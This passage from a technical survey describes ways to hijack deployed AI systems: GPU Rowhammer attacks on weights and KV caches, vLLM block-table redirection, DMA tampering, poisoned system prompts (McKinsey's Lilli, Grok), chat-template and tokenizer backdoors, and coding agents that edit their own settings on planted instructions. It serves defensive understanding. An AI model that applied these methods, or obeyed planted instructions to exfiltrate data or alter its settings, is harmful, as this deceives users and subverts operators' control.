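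Most weights are smaller than 1 in size, so their top exponent bit is 0 and flipping it multiplies them by 65,536. A neuron adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs, so one product tens of thousands of times larger than the rest alone determines the sum. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format, the exponent has three more bits, and the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

### Rowhammer on graphics cards

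GPU memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks, so the memory chip has to keep refreshing every row of cells. In GDDR6, the memory on many workstation graphics cards, this happens at least every 32 milliseconds. Reading a row makes cells in the rows beside it leak faster. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads a few rows so rapidly that a cell in a neighbouring row changes its value before the next refresh.

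The attacker does not need write access to the neighbouring row, which may hold another customer's data. Memory makers have added circuits that track heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also read many decoy rows to overload them.

Researchers had studied Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory for about a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate graphics card. The researchers attacked four banks (small sections of the memory) of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a 48-gigabyte workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and found eight bits that flipped. The attacker shares the card with the victim and arranges for the victim's weights to occupy one of the vulnerable spots. Flipping a single top exponent bit cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers, which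 normally score between 57% and 80%, to almost zero.

The attack assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) memory was off. ECC stores a few check bits with the data. On these cards, it can repair one flipped bit in a group of 16 bytes and detect, but not repair, two. After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised customers to turn ECC on, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. Some cloud companies rent out these cards with it off by default.

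### From a flipped bit to the whole machine

Eight flips in unpredictable places give an attacker very little control. Three later projects gained much more control from a flip by targeting the GPU's page tables instead of the weights. Page tables translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory, and the GPU stores them in the same memory as everything else. The attackers flipped a bit in one of their own page table entries so that it pointed to another part of the tables. After that one flip, their program could rewrite its own translations and write to any location in the GPU's memory, including other people's models.

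In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 high-end Nvidia cards from two generations and produced an average of 129 bit flips per bank. Nearly all the A6000 cards were vulnerable. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. Both teams then redirected the GPU's page tables to the host computer's main memory and so took over the whole machine.

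That last step works only if the input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) is off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can read or write. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that default BIOS settings leave it disabled.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, took over a machine with the IOMMU on. Even with this protection, the GPU must be able to write to some main memory belonging to its driver, the software that controls it. The researchers found dozens of places where Nvidia's driver uses values from the GPU without checking them. By supplying false values, they made the driver overwrite its own protected memory, which gave them a root shell (full administrator control). They did this on an A6000 with ECC off. They note that the attack does not work if the operator has disabled unified virtual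 memory, a feature that lets the GPU and the main processor share addresses.

ECC still stopped all of these attacks, because it repairs single flips. To defeat it, an attacker must flip at least two bits in the same 16 bytes, which takes far more flips. Earlier attacks read every row in their pattern about equally often, so most of the reads went to decoys and few to the rows that do the damage. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) got far more flips by working out when the protective circuits act and concentrating many more reads on the damaging rows. With ECC off, four workstation cards produced between about 72,000 flips per gigabyte (the A4000) and 377,000 (the A5000). A full takeover took about a minute on each card, compared with between 7 minutes and 22 hours using GPUHammer's reading pattern.

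The researchers then turned ECC on. They could do this only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other cards did not allow it. Across four banks they caused 94 double errors and one triple error. ECC treated the triple error as a single one and flipped a fourth bit to correct it, so the program continued with corrupted data. This was enough to take over the machine even with the IOMMU on.

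A double error normally makes the GPU kill every running program, but this happens about 10 milliseconds after the GPU detects the error, and the attack finished in less than one millisecond. This second route needed the IOMMU off, and only 26 of the 94 double errors were in useful places. Finding the right bits took about four days, after which the attack took under two minutes. ECC is still useful because it lengthens the work from about a minute to several days, and a rising count of corrected errors can alert the operator. However, GPUThor reports that this counter largely stops increasing after a few thousand errors.

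The table below compares the five attacks. Lin, Qu and colleagues compiled the flip rates from each team's published results. Most of these rates come from only a few banks of one card, so small differences between them mean little.

| Attack | Cards on which it worked | Flips per gigabyte, RTX A6000 | With ECC on | With the IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Stopped | Makes no difference, as the attack stays on the GPU |
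| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 18 | Stopped | Main memory protected |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Stopped | Still takes over the machine |
| GDDRHammer | Most of 25 cards tested | 758 | Stopped | Main memory protected |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Still works on the A6000 | Still works with a triple error, but not with a double one |

The IOMMU is less of an obstacle to an attacker who only wants to change a model. It controls the GPU's access to main memory, but the loaded weights are in the GPU's own memory, where an attacker who controls the page tables can already write. ECC also stops helping once the attacker has that control. It detects data that has changed since a program last wrote it, but when the attacker writes a new weight in the normal way, the card stores new check bits to match.

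All five attacks used workstation or consumer cards with GDDR6 memory. The largest models usually run on server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Lin, Qu and colleagues got no bit flips on the HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 cards they tried. This is good evidence that the existing attacks don't transfer to the main AI services, but weaker evidence that those services are safe, because GDDR6 cards also looked highly resistant in 2025, when the best result was eight flips. According to Lin, Yan and colleagues, Nvidia's notice lists several generations of GPU as possibly affected, including the Hopper and Blackwell data-centre chips.

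### Breaking a model and redirecting it

None of these five demonstrations made a model serve a new purpose. GPUHammer sabotaged classifiers by flipping bits, which destroyed their accuracy. GPUBreach also sabotaged classifiers, but less visibly. After gaining write access to the whole card, Lin, Yan and colleagues altered one instruction in cuBLAS, the Nvidia library that multiplies matrices, and left the weights alone. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, equivalent to guessing among 1,000 categories, while running time changed by less than 7%. An operator who re-checked the weights in GPU memory would find them unchanged.

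The GPUBreach team also read a language model's weights out of a running server, so a hijacker with the same access can find the weights as well as overwrite them. With an open model, the hijacker could prepare a small edit in advance, such as the seven-neuron backdoor that Zeng and colleagues built, and write it into the loaded copy. Nobody in these projects tried this. I can think of no technical obstacle, but a live server might present practical ones that only an experiment would reveal.

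Other researchers have tried to redirect models with bit flips alone, without first taking over the card. This is harder because most flips do nothing useful for the attacker. The clearest physical results are PrisonBreak and TFL, which *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) summarises. PrisonBreak flips bits in selected weights so that a model stops refusing harmful requests. TFL makes a model give the attacker's answers to selected prompts. Both teams caused real flips with Rowhammer, PrisonBreak's in GPU memory and TFL's in a computer's main memory.

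Claims about what a single bit flip can do need more caution. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, searched Qwen and DeepSeek model files for their most sensitive bits. They report that flipping one bit can produce factual errors, poor reasoning or harmful replies, including the statement that humans should be exterminated. In the harmful group, 91.2% of the sampled replies got past the model's safety training. But the average accuracy of these models was 5.2%, compared with 57.3% after random flips. Such an inaccurate model would be of little use to anyone, and its users would soon complain.

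The same team also describes a remote attack that flipped the chosen bit in as little as 31.7 seconds and cut accuracy from 73.5% to zero. The attacker first gains remote access to the victim's machine and runs a program on it. Many intruders with that much access could probably change the model in easier ways.

In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker could choose which bits to flip without the victim's weights. This matters because many companies fine-tune a public model and keep the result private. The attacker starts with the public model and looks for the layer that most changes the spread of the model's internal values. Within that layer, the attacker scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of its input. The attacker then tries flipping the top bit of each high-scoring weight in turn and keeps the flip that best achieves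 the goal.

The researchers found that the same bit locations remained effective after fine-tuning. They tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and report that a few bit flips could achieve an attacker's goal, such as making the model put every input in the same category. They searched for the bits on an offline copy and rely on earlier Rowhammer work for the claim that an attacker could flip them in a victim's memory. Even if that is right, constant output is a crude form of hijacking. A filter that approves every message would help a spammer, but employees would soon notice an assistant that gives them all the same answer.

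### Corrupting the model's working memory

A bit flip in the weights affects every user until the server reloads the model, while one in the working memory can affect a single answer. As a language model reads a prompt, it saves intermediate results for each token in a store called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token it writes.

Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025), in *CacheTrap*, flipped one bit in the stored results for the last token of the prompt, which has the most influence on what comes next. They chose the bit by a method much like the one in *Invisible Hands*, knowing only the model's general design. They tested five open models that had been fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions or sort questions into types. For every possible answer, they found a bit that, when flipped, made the model give that answer at least 97% of the time,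 whatever the question. The attack did not alter the model's weights, so the model behaved exactly as before when nobody flipped the bit.

This is much closer to hijacking than a general loss of accuracy is, because an attacker could decide the outcome of one query without affecting the others. The evidence would also vanish when the conversation ended. But the attacker can choose only among a few fixed answers. CacheTrap did not make a model write a misleading paragraph or issue a command to a tool.

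Most of these results come from flips the researchers made in software. They also repeated GPUHammer's attack on an A6000 and found one bit that flipped in two separate runs. They report that they then flipped the chosen bit in the working memory of Llama 3.1 8B and got the answer they wanted every time. The technical description leaves some doubt about this because it calls the target, "bit 15", the top exponent bit. In the 16-bit format described above, bit 15 is the sign and bit 14 is the top exponent bit. Wang, Boy and colleagues credit CacheTrap's hardware work only with reproducing GPUHammer's flips. I would therefore treat CacheTrap as a strong software result with an uncertain physical demonstration. The attack also depends on a single flip, which ECC would repair.

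### Giving one customer another customer's context

BlockJack tampers with a table that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, uses to organise the model's working memory. vLLM handles requests from many users at once. It divides this memory, the KV cache, into numbered blocks of 16 tokens, and the table lists which blocks belong to which request.

Suppose a patient's description of their symptoms is in block 5 and the attacker's request is in block 7. In binary these numbers are 101 and 111, so flipping the middle bit of the patient's table entry changes 5 to 7. The model then answers the patient based on the attacker's text, even though the weights, the prompt and the contents of every block are unchanged. Flipping the same bit in the attacker's entry makes the model answer the attacker using the patient's text, which breaches confidentiality.

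In one example from Wang, Boy and colleagues, a patient described crushing chest pain, numbness in the left arm and cold sweats. The unaltered model advised immediate medical attention. The attacker's request described mild chest pain that seemed related to food and stress. After the flip, the model replied to the patient by discussing acid reflux and muscle strain, and suggested consulting a professional for an evaluation. There was little reason for suspicion, because the reply was about chest pain and looked sensible.

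The researchers repeated this with 248 scenarios built from real patient messages and seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They counted how often the redirected answer recommended less urgent care and still seemed to fit the patient's question. The rate ranged from 5.2% to 41.1%, depending on the model and on which of five language models judged the answers. The judges disagreed widely, with figures for Llama 3.2 1B ranging from 5.2% to 31.9%. The results show that the attack can change medical advice in a chosen direction, but they do not give a precise rate.

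For these tests the researchers edited the table directly. They also carried out 20 physical Rowhammer campaigns of up to 90 minutes each on a desktop computer that ran the CPU version of vLLM and had ordinary DDR4 memory known to be vulnerable. The altered context reached the victim's answer in 8 of 10 campaigns, and the victim's text leaked to the attacker in 3 of 10.

The experimenters used privileged software to place the table on the vulnerable part of the memory and paused vLLM while they hammered, neither of which a real customer could do. Without that software, they placed the table there in only 36 of 302 attempts. An attacker must also predict the block numbers. This is feasible on a freshly started server, but on one that has already used all its blocks, the attacker may redirect a random customer. The researchers leave an attack on GPU memory to future work.

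BlockJack showed that serving software used a small table without checking it, that corrupting the table is enough to redirect another customer, and that real bit flips can corrupt it. It has not shown that one paying customer of a commercial service can do this to another. The developers of vLLM and of Sonar, a related program, confirmed the problem and wrote patches that compare each table entry with a separate record before using it. In the researchers' tests, the patches rejected every corrupted entry.

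### Writing to memory through another device

Many devices in a server, such as network cards, have direct memory access (DMA), which lets them copy data to and from memory without going through the main processor. An attacker who controls one of these devices can read or overwrite any memory it can reach. Unlike Rowhammer, this lets the attacker write exact values instead of depending on which bits happen to flip.

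In 2026, CNN reported that Eclypsium, a hardware security firm in Portland, had demonstrated such an attack by remotely changing the weights of a model running on an Nvidia computing platform. This greatly raised the model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. In a second scenario, a model on the tampered hardware told a user who asked about chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

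The attacker generally needs network access to either the data processing unit (DPU), a small computer on a chip that helps run a data centre, or the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that administrators use to manage a server remotely. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the machine's memory, including the model. According to Eclypsium, this takes less than a minute and the user sees no sign of it.

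The attack also works only if the operator has disabled certain security settings, which CNN's story does not name. The IOMMU, the standard protection against devices that reach outside their own part of memory, may be one of them. An Nvidia spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that the effectiveness of such controls "depends on how they are configured and used", and said it was working with Nvidia to make sure the controls worked.

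CNN asked two independent hardware security experts to review the findings, and both considered them credible. Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks and he saw no reason to doubt the results. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, called it "a pretty general attack path on modern infrastructure" and said solutions have to start much deeper in the system. Their comments are consistent with Nvidia's, since a familiar type of attack can still work.

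Eclypsium's attack is the most direct demonstration of hijacking a loaded model, because the researchers changed the weights and moved the answers in a direction they had chosen. It is also the least documented attack described here. CNN's story doesn't include the model's name, the probabilities before and after the change, how often the altered model gave the dangerous medical advice, or how well it did on other questions. Without those details, it's hard to know whether Eclypsium made a precise edit or a blunt one that a routine test would expose.

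The risk to real data centres depends on how many leave those settings off and how easily an intruder can reach a DPU or BMC. CNN did not estimate how many leave them off, but it reported that the security researcher HD Moore disclosed several BMC vulnerabilities in the summer of 2026, which offer a way into the hardware that Eclypsium used. Confidential computing isolates a running workload from the rest of the machine and is meant to limit this kind of access, but Lin, Yan and colleagues say they do not know whether GPUBreach would work on systems that use it.

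## Altering the system's instructions and settings

A deployed system's instructions and settings are mostly short text, so changing them takes far less skill than editing weights or flipping bits in memory. The change survives a restart because the host loads the altered text again.

### How one record reaches every user

The host reads the system prompt from a database record or a file and puts it before the user's question. Most language-model services are stateless by default, keeping nothing between requests (Guo and Cai, 2025, *System Prompt Poisoning*). The host must therefore resend the earlier conversation with each request, along with the system prompt.

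Suppose an assistant has 20,000 users and somebody adds a sentence to its stored system prompt telling it to recommend one pension provider. Every request the host then sends to the model contains that sentence, whichever user is asking. The attacker doesn't have to contact any user or alter the model. Some hosts keep a copy of the prompt in memory for speed, so the change may not take effect until they refresh that copy.

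Developers train chat models to treat text in the system prompt as the operator's and to give it priority over what users write. A model can't check where that text came from, so an unauthorised sentence added there gets the same priority.

Guo and Cai define the attack formally. Let f(s, x) be the model's answer to a user's message x under the system prompt s. A prompt s′ is poisoned if f(s′, x) ≠ f(s, x) for every x in some non-empty set X of messages, and the larger X is, the wider the attack. This definition also covers honest edits, since a developer who corrects a mistake in the prompt changes some answers too. A change is a hijacking only if the editor had no authority to make it, which the model's answers cannot show.

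### How well an altered prompt works

Guo and Cai tested altered prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three DeepSeek models. The simplest change, a direct order, worked on all five tasks and all the models. For example, when the prompt stated that the code under review had no vulnerabilities, the models stopped reporting flaws they had found before. Mislabeled examples in the prompt also worked, but mainly on messages that resembled them.

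The subtlest change used examples with correct answers and bad reasoning. One example concluded that 9.8 is greater than 9.7 because 8 is greater than 7. A model that copies this method will wrongly conclude that 7.18 is greater than 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8. A reviewer who checked only the answers in the prompt would find nothing wrong. These examples misled models that answer directly more than they misled large reasoning models, which often noticed the inconsistency and hesitated. Guo and Cai rate each combination as highly, partly or not effective, so their results don't show how often an attack succeeds.

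In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a rule to the system prompts of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 that any text containing a certain word or sentence should get the attacker's chosen label. On five classification tasks, such as spam detection, the models gave that label to between 91% and 100% of the texts with this trigger. On a task with two labels, an unaltered model would give the chosen label to about 50% of the texts, because it was the correct label for half of them. Accuracy on texts without the trigger fell by at most 5.4 percentage points and in several cases rose slightly.

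All these models are from 2025 or earlier. Newer models follow instructions more reliably, so a plain order should work at least as well on them, but they may also be better at recognising a suspicious one.

### Writable prompts at McKinsey and elsewhere

Lilli is the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI assistant. More than 70% of the firm's roughly 43,000 employees use it, sending over 500,000 prompts a month. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, had its own AI agent attack Lilli without a password or inside knowledge. Most public information about the result comes from CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March.

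The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests. Twenty-two of them did not require a login, and one of these saved users' searches in Lilli's database by turning each request into a command in SQL, the language that most business databases use. A request consists of named fields and their values. Lilli's code safely passed the values to the database separately, as data. But it copied the field names straight into the command, so anyone who could choose a field name could add instructions to the command, a flaw called SQL injection.

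CodeWall says its agent used error messages to work out how to structure the command over 15 attempts, and had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the run cost $20 in tokens. The database contained 46.5 million chat messages, and the agent also reached the firm's document store. Lilli's system prompts, which would be more useful to a hijacker, were in the same database.

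CodeWall says an attacker "could have rewritten those prompts" with a single command. The company does not claim to have rewritten any, describes all its testing as verification only, and published no evidence of a test write. The security site BeyondMachines reports that independent analysts noticed the lack of screenshots, sample attacks and evidence about privilege boundaries. Privilege boundaries matter because a database account may be allowed to add rows to a table of searches but not to change a table of prompts. CodeWall's claim of full write access implies that Lilli had no such limit, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

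Reports of the case also differ on the number of prompts. CodeWall counts system prompts and model configurations together, as 95 configurations across 12 types of model. It first lists them among the things its agent found beyond the database, then says the prompts were in the database. Fanatical Futurist (2026) reports this as 95 system prompts, all writable, but CodeWall gives no separate count of prompts and does not say how many of the 95 configurations an attacker could have changed.

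CodeWall wrote to McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day. A McKinsey spokesperson told the news site The Register that the firm had fixed the problems. According to The Decoder, the spokesperson also said that an outside forensic firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. That statement does not cover whether anyone had changed a prompt, which would not require reading client data.

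CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt, unlike a compromised server, "leaves no log trail". This is true of monitoring software that looks for changed files or new programs, since the attack involves neither. But the change is still a database command, and most business databases can record every command that alters data, with the time and the account, although the operator generally has to turn this on. CodeWall doesn't say whether McKinsey had done so.

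Other traces are likely even without such a record. The 15 attempts produced error messages that the application may have logged, and comparing the prompt with an older backup would reveal the change. These traces might not identify the attacker, because the injected command runs under the application's own account. An investigator would have to match the command with a web request made at the same time. CodeWall's claim is therefore better read as a warning about how operators commonly store prompts than as a statement about prompts in general.

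In the second case, which followed the reports about Lilli, Rehme, Piontek and Marx of the consultancy Security Research Labs examined an assistant that a large, unnamed organisation had put on the public internet. They report in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent* that its developers had left a debugging mode on, so one faulty request returned an error page containing the system prompt and the administrator's username and password. Without needing an injection, the researchers used these credentials to log in to the control panel, where they could change the assistant's persona, model parameters and behavioural settings. They do not report changing anything, and the organisation has since fixed the flaws. They note that each step used a well-known mistake in ordinary web software and none involved the AI.

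### Grok's unauthorised prompt change

No one reported an altered prompt in either of those cases. An altered prompt did reach the public at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the bot that writes these answers. Grok then began bringing up the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts.

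Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours, that many were deleted, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. The company's eventual statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, says that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke internal policy, and that whoever made it bypassed the existing review process for prompts. xAI then restored the previous version.

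xAI did not name the person or give a motive. That the change was unauthorised also rests on the company's word. This matters because the same edit by someone with authority would have been an editorial decision, however unpopular, and not a hijacking. The statement does give the time of the change to within minutes, so xAI evidently had some record of it, which counts against the idea that altered prompts leave no trace.

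The edit was clumsy as a hijacking because it pushed one subject into unrelated conversations, and users noticed almost immediately. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa would have reached fewer people but might have lasted much longer. The trade-off between reach and secrecy that Banerjee described for backdoors also applies to prompts.

In a similar episode three months earlier, in February 2025, an altered prompt shielded Musk from claims that he spreads misinformation. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that reviewers reportedly missed the change before a larger update. In May, by contrast, somebody avoided the review.

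After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* also mentions a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It is unclear how fully xAI kept these promises. Outsiders can see whether a prompt is on GitHub but not whether Grok uses it, and they cannot observe the review checks or the monitoring team.

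### Coding agents with editable instructions

Coding agents, which write and run programs on a developer's computer, often read their standing instructions from plain text files on the same machine. Any software the developer installs may be able to edit those files. Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (2026) describes one such case, which the security company's researchers found in a bundle named Haiou.

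The bundle described in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) offers to remove the safety restrictions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and also adds a lasting instruction to Codex's global settings. The agent then answers an ordinary greeting with an advertisement for a third-party AI gateway, a service that passes requests on to AI models. The researchers saw no data theft and no indication that the gateway was malicious. They also found signs that the bundle's developer had experimented with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In their tests, Claude Code identified the added text as an attack and did not follow it.

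Guo, Tang and Huang (2025) describe a scheme in which attackers take over a platform that distributes AI services and add hidden prompts, so that the answers contain covert advertising or propaganda. An instruction to favour one supplier when a developer asks for technical advice would work in the same way and be much harder to notice than an advertisement.

The agent can also make the change itself. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) covers tests by the company Forever Security, which had found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer. In its tests, Codex treated such a file as genuine project guidance, altered its own settings and ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. The altered settings applied to every later session on that computer. Claude Code was harder to fool and the researchers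 had to use a different file, but about half the time it changed a setting to send its requests to their server instead of Anthropic's.

### Model choice, routing and tool permissions

If an intruder changes the address to which an agent sends its requests, whoever runs the server at the new address can read those requests and answer in the model's place. An intruder can also change the setting that names the model, perhaps to an older version that the operator had stopped using because it was easier to manipulate.

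Some operators use software to choose the model for each query. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) describes a common design in which a router scores each query and sends it to a strong, expensive model if the score is above a threshold τ, and to a cheaper one otherwise. If five queries score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and τ is 0.45, three of them go to the strong model. If somebody raises τ to 0.95, all five go to the cheaper one, and users see the same interface as before. Operators adjust τ to control costs, so a malicious change might be mistaken for a budget decision.

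*RerouteGuard* (2026) lists three harms from wrong routing: higher bills, worse answers, and harmful requests that reach a model with weaker safeguards. Both papers study attackers who can only send queries and must trick the router with added text. An intruder who could change the routing threshold τ would not need to trick the router, but would have less precise control because the same threshold applies to every user.

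Tool permissions can block actions that the model's instructions fail to prevent. A model told to ask before it books leave may still fail to ask, but if the host's list of allowed tools leaves out the payroll system, the host will refuse a payroll request whatever the model writes. An intruder who alters only the prompt is therefore limited to the tools the operator already allowed. One who can also edit the permissions can add a tool or remove the step at which a person approves an action. The Claude Code test illustrates the combination, because once the agent was sending its requests to the researchers' server, that server could instruct it to run commands outside its sandbox, which normally restricts what the commands can access.

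### Chat templates

The text template, or chat template, is the part of the configuration most like a program. It joins the messages into one marked sequence and can contain conditions and loops, usually written in the Jinja2 template language. The server runs the template on every request, so anyone who can change it can rewrite the model's input.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, used this to plant backdoors without changing any weights. Let m be the conversation, T(m) the text that the original template makes from it, and π an instruction the attacker wants to add. The altered template T′ follows a simple rule:

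T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger;
T′(m) = T(m), otherwise.

The hidden instruction comes before the operator's system prompt. When the trigger is absent, the model receives exactly the text it would have received anyway, so the change has no effect on ordinary answers. The Lazarus edit described earlier only has a bound on how much it disturbs them. Testing the system's answers will therefore reveal nothing unless a tester happens to use the trigger. The addition takes fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds.

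The researchers tested 18 open models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Their first hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers whenever the user wrote "please answer precisely". Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. One altered system, asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, answered a doctor instead of a priest. Without the trigger phrase, or with it and a clean template, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points, which must come from the phrase itself or from chance.

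Making a model give wrong answers on request is closer to selective sabotage than to giving it a new purpose. A second test, which made the model include a web address the attacker chose, is a clearer case of hijacking. The models included the address about 90% of the time when it was visible and 81% of the time when it was hidden in the formatting. They never did so unless both the backdoor and the trigger were present.

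Fogel and colleagues then attacked agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and email, two of the three models carried out the attacker's goal in 61% and 69% of triggered runs, and the third, Qwen3-8B, in 19%. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. The researchers attribute Qwen's lower rate to its long reasoning before acting, which often ran out of room or covered only the user's task. In every successful attack on Qwen, its written reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction, so an operator monitoring that reasoning could have caught the attack.

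The researchers also tested altered models in two complete systems. In a browser agent, the altered model sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials that reached a checkout page, then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials that did not reach one. In OpenHands, a platform for software engineering agents, the altered model added a link to the researchers' script to the web applications it built, but only after the developer had used the trigger phrase. Both tests used small samples, but the benchmarks included thousands of runs.

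The paper argues that defences against prompt injection cannot detect this attack because they inspect only what users and documents supply. A defence in AgentDojo that marks off outside text made no measurable difference. On a second benchmark, a warning in the prompt cut the attack's success rate against one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks. These results support the paper's argument about the defences tested. A filter that read the finished prompt, after the template had run, would at least have the hidden instruction in its input.

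*BadTemplate* found more variation between models. Wang, Li and colleagues put their labelling rule into the templates of six open models. With a trigger word, Llama 3.1 70B gave the attacker's label to 99.97% of news articles, compared with a baseline of 25%. When sorting Amazon products into six categories, it did so for only 35.6%, and Mistral Small for 16.6%, the same as with an unaltered template. The commercial models they tested scored at least 92.5% on the same products. Outsiders cannot change those models' templates, so the researchers put the rule in the system prompt, and these scores measure the effect of a changed prompt, not a changed template. The researchers suggest that models that follow instructions better are easier to redirect. Fogel and colleagues agree, but note that they found only a correlation.

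An attacker without access to the operator's server can publish an altered file and wait for someone to install it. Developers often release only full-size weights, and volunteers compress them into GGUF, a format that packs the weights, template and tokenizer into one file. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, with 3,130 distinct templates. They uploaded several altered models, and the site's security scans raised no warning. The scans look for malicious code, but an altered template contains only ordinary text and logic. The researchers removed the models and reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models at home. Neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

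### Tokenizers

A tokenizer is software that converts text to and from numbered tokens, using a vocabulary file that pairs each token with its number. The model learned the meaning of the numbers in training, so if someone changes the pairings, the affected words in a user's input will reach the model as different words, and the affected parts of the model's output will be converted to the wrong words.

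NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* describes how an attacker can change an instruction's meaning by editing the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers for the model. In one model's vocabulary, "deny" is 9772 and "allow" is 3499. If an attacker changes the entry for "deny" to 3499, the instruction "deny all unauthorized users" reaches the model as "allow all unauthorized users". An attacker can also alter the output, so that the model correctly answers "deny" but the tokenizer prints "allow". Common tokenizer software does not check that every word has its own number. A log that keeps only the text would show a sensible instruction followed by an unexplained answer, so NVIDIA recommends logging the numbers too.

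*Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) presented an early version of the attack. It replaced a model's tokenizer with one that behaved normally except on chosen words, because finding the right changes to the weights would have required too much computing power.

In *Tokenizer Tampering*, written for the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) applied tokenizer tampering to agents. Agents write their tool requests as text, so a changed vocabulary entry can alter a request after the model has written it. In one demonstration, a single changed entry routed every web address the model wrote through the researchers' server. In another, each genuine tool request was accompanied by a second one that sent out the machine's passwords and access keys. Neither attack changed the model's weights, and the same method applies to the three main file formats for open models.

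Divyanshu reports no success rates, but they would add little, because the substitution happens whenever the model produces the altered token. This also makes the attack easier to notice. An altered template can be set to act only on a trigger, but a changed token affects every conversation in which it appears, so a common one will soon appear where the substitution makes no sense. In the second demonstration, the attacker's server had to send back an instruction not to mention the extra requests in order to hide them. In the third, the model told the user about the command that had actually run, which was not the one the user had asked for.

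Some changes to a tokenizer can cause harm without redirecting the model. Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* warns that an altered file can make the same text use two or three times as many tokens, which raises bills and shortens the conversations a model can handle. It adds that a bug or an unchecked update can have the same effect, so an operator who notices the increase may well look for a mistake before suspecting an attacker.

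A tampered tokenizer also lasts longer than many edits to the weights. Later fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor in the weights, as the experiments on edited facts showed, but it normally doesn't change the vocabulary. Every model built from the altered package keeps the altered entry until someone compares the file with a clean copy.

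## Altering the data the system retrieves and remembers

An AI assistant that answers staff questions from company documents will often repeat a false statement it finds in them. A hijacker can therefore change its answers by writing to the retrieval store or the agent memory, without changing the model, system prompt or settings.

### How a planted passage displaces a genuine one

The host picks passages by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the question's. Each embedding is a vector, or list, of n numbers, so for a question q and a passage d the full formula is

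cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + … + qₙdₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(d₁² + … + dₙ²)).

The highest-scoring passages, often between three and ten of them, go into the prompt.

Suppose n is 2 and the assistant uses the top three passages. The employee's question about carrying leave into January has the vector (4, 3), whose length is √(16 + 9) = 5. A passage with the vector (3, 4) also has length 5, so it scores (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96. The attacker adds one passage to a store of four.

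| Passage | Vector | Cosine similarity | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How annual leave works | (15, 8) | 84/85 = 0.988 | 1 | 1 |
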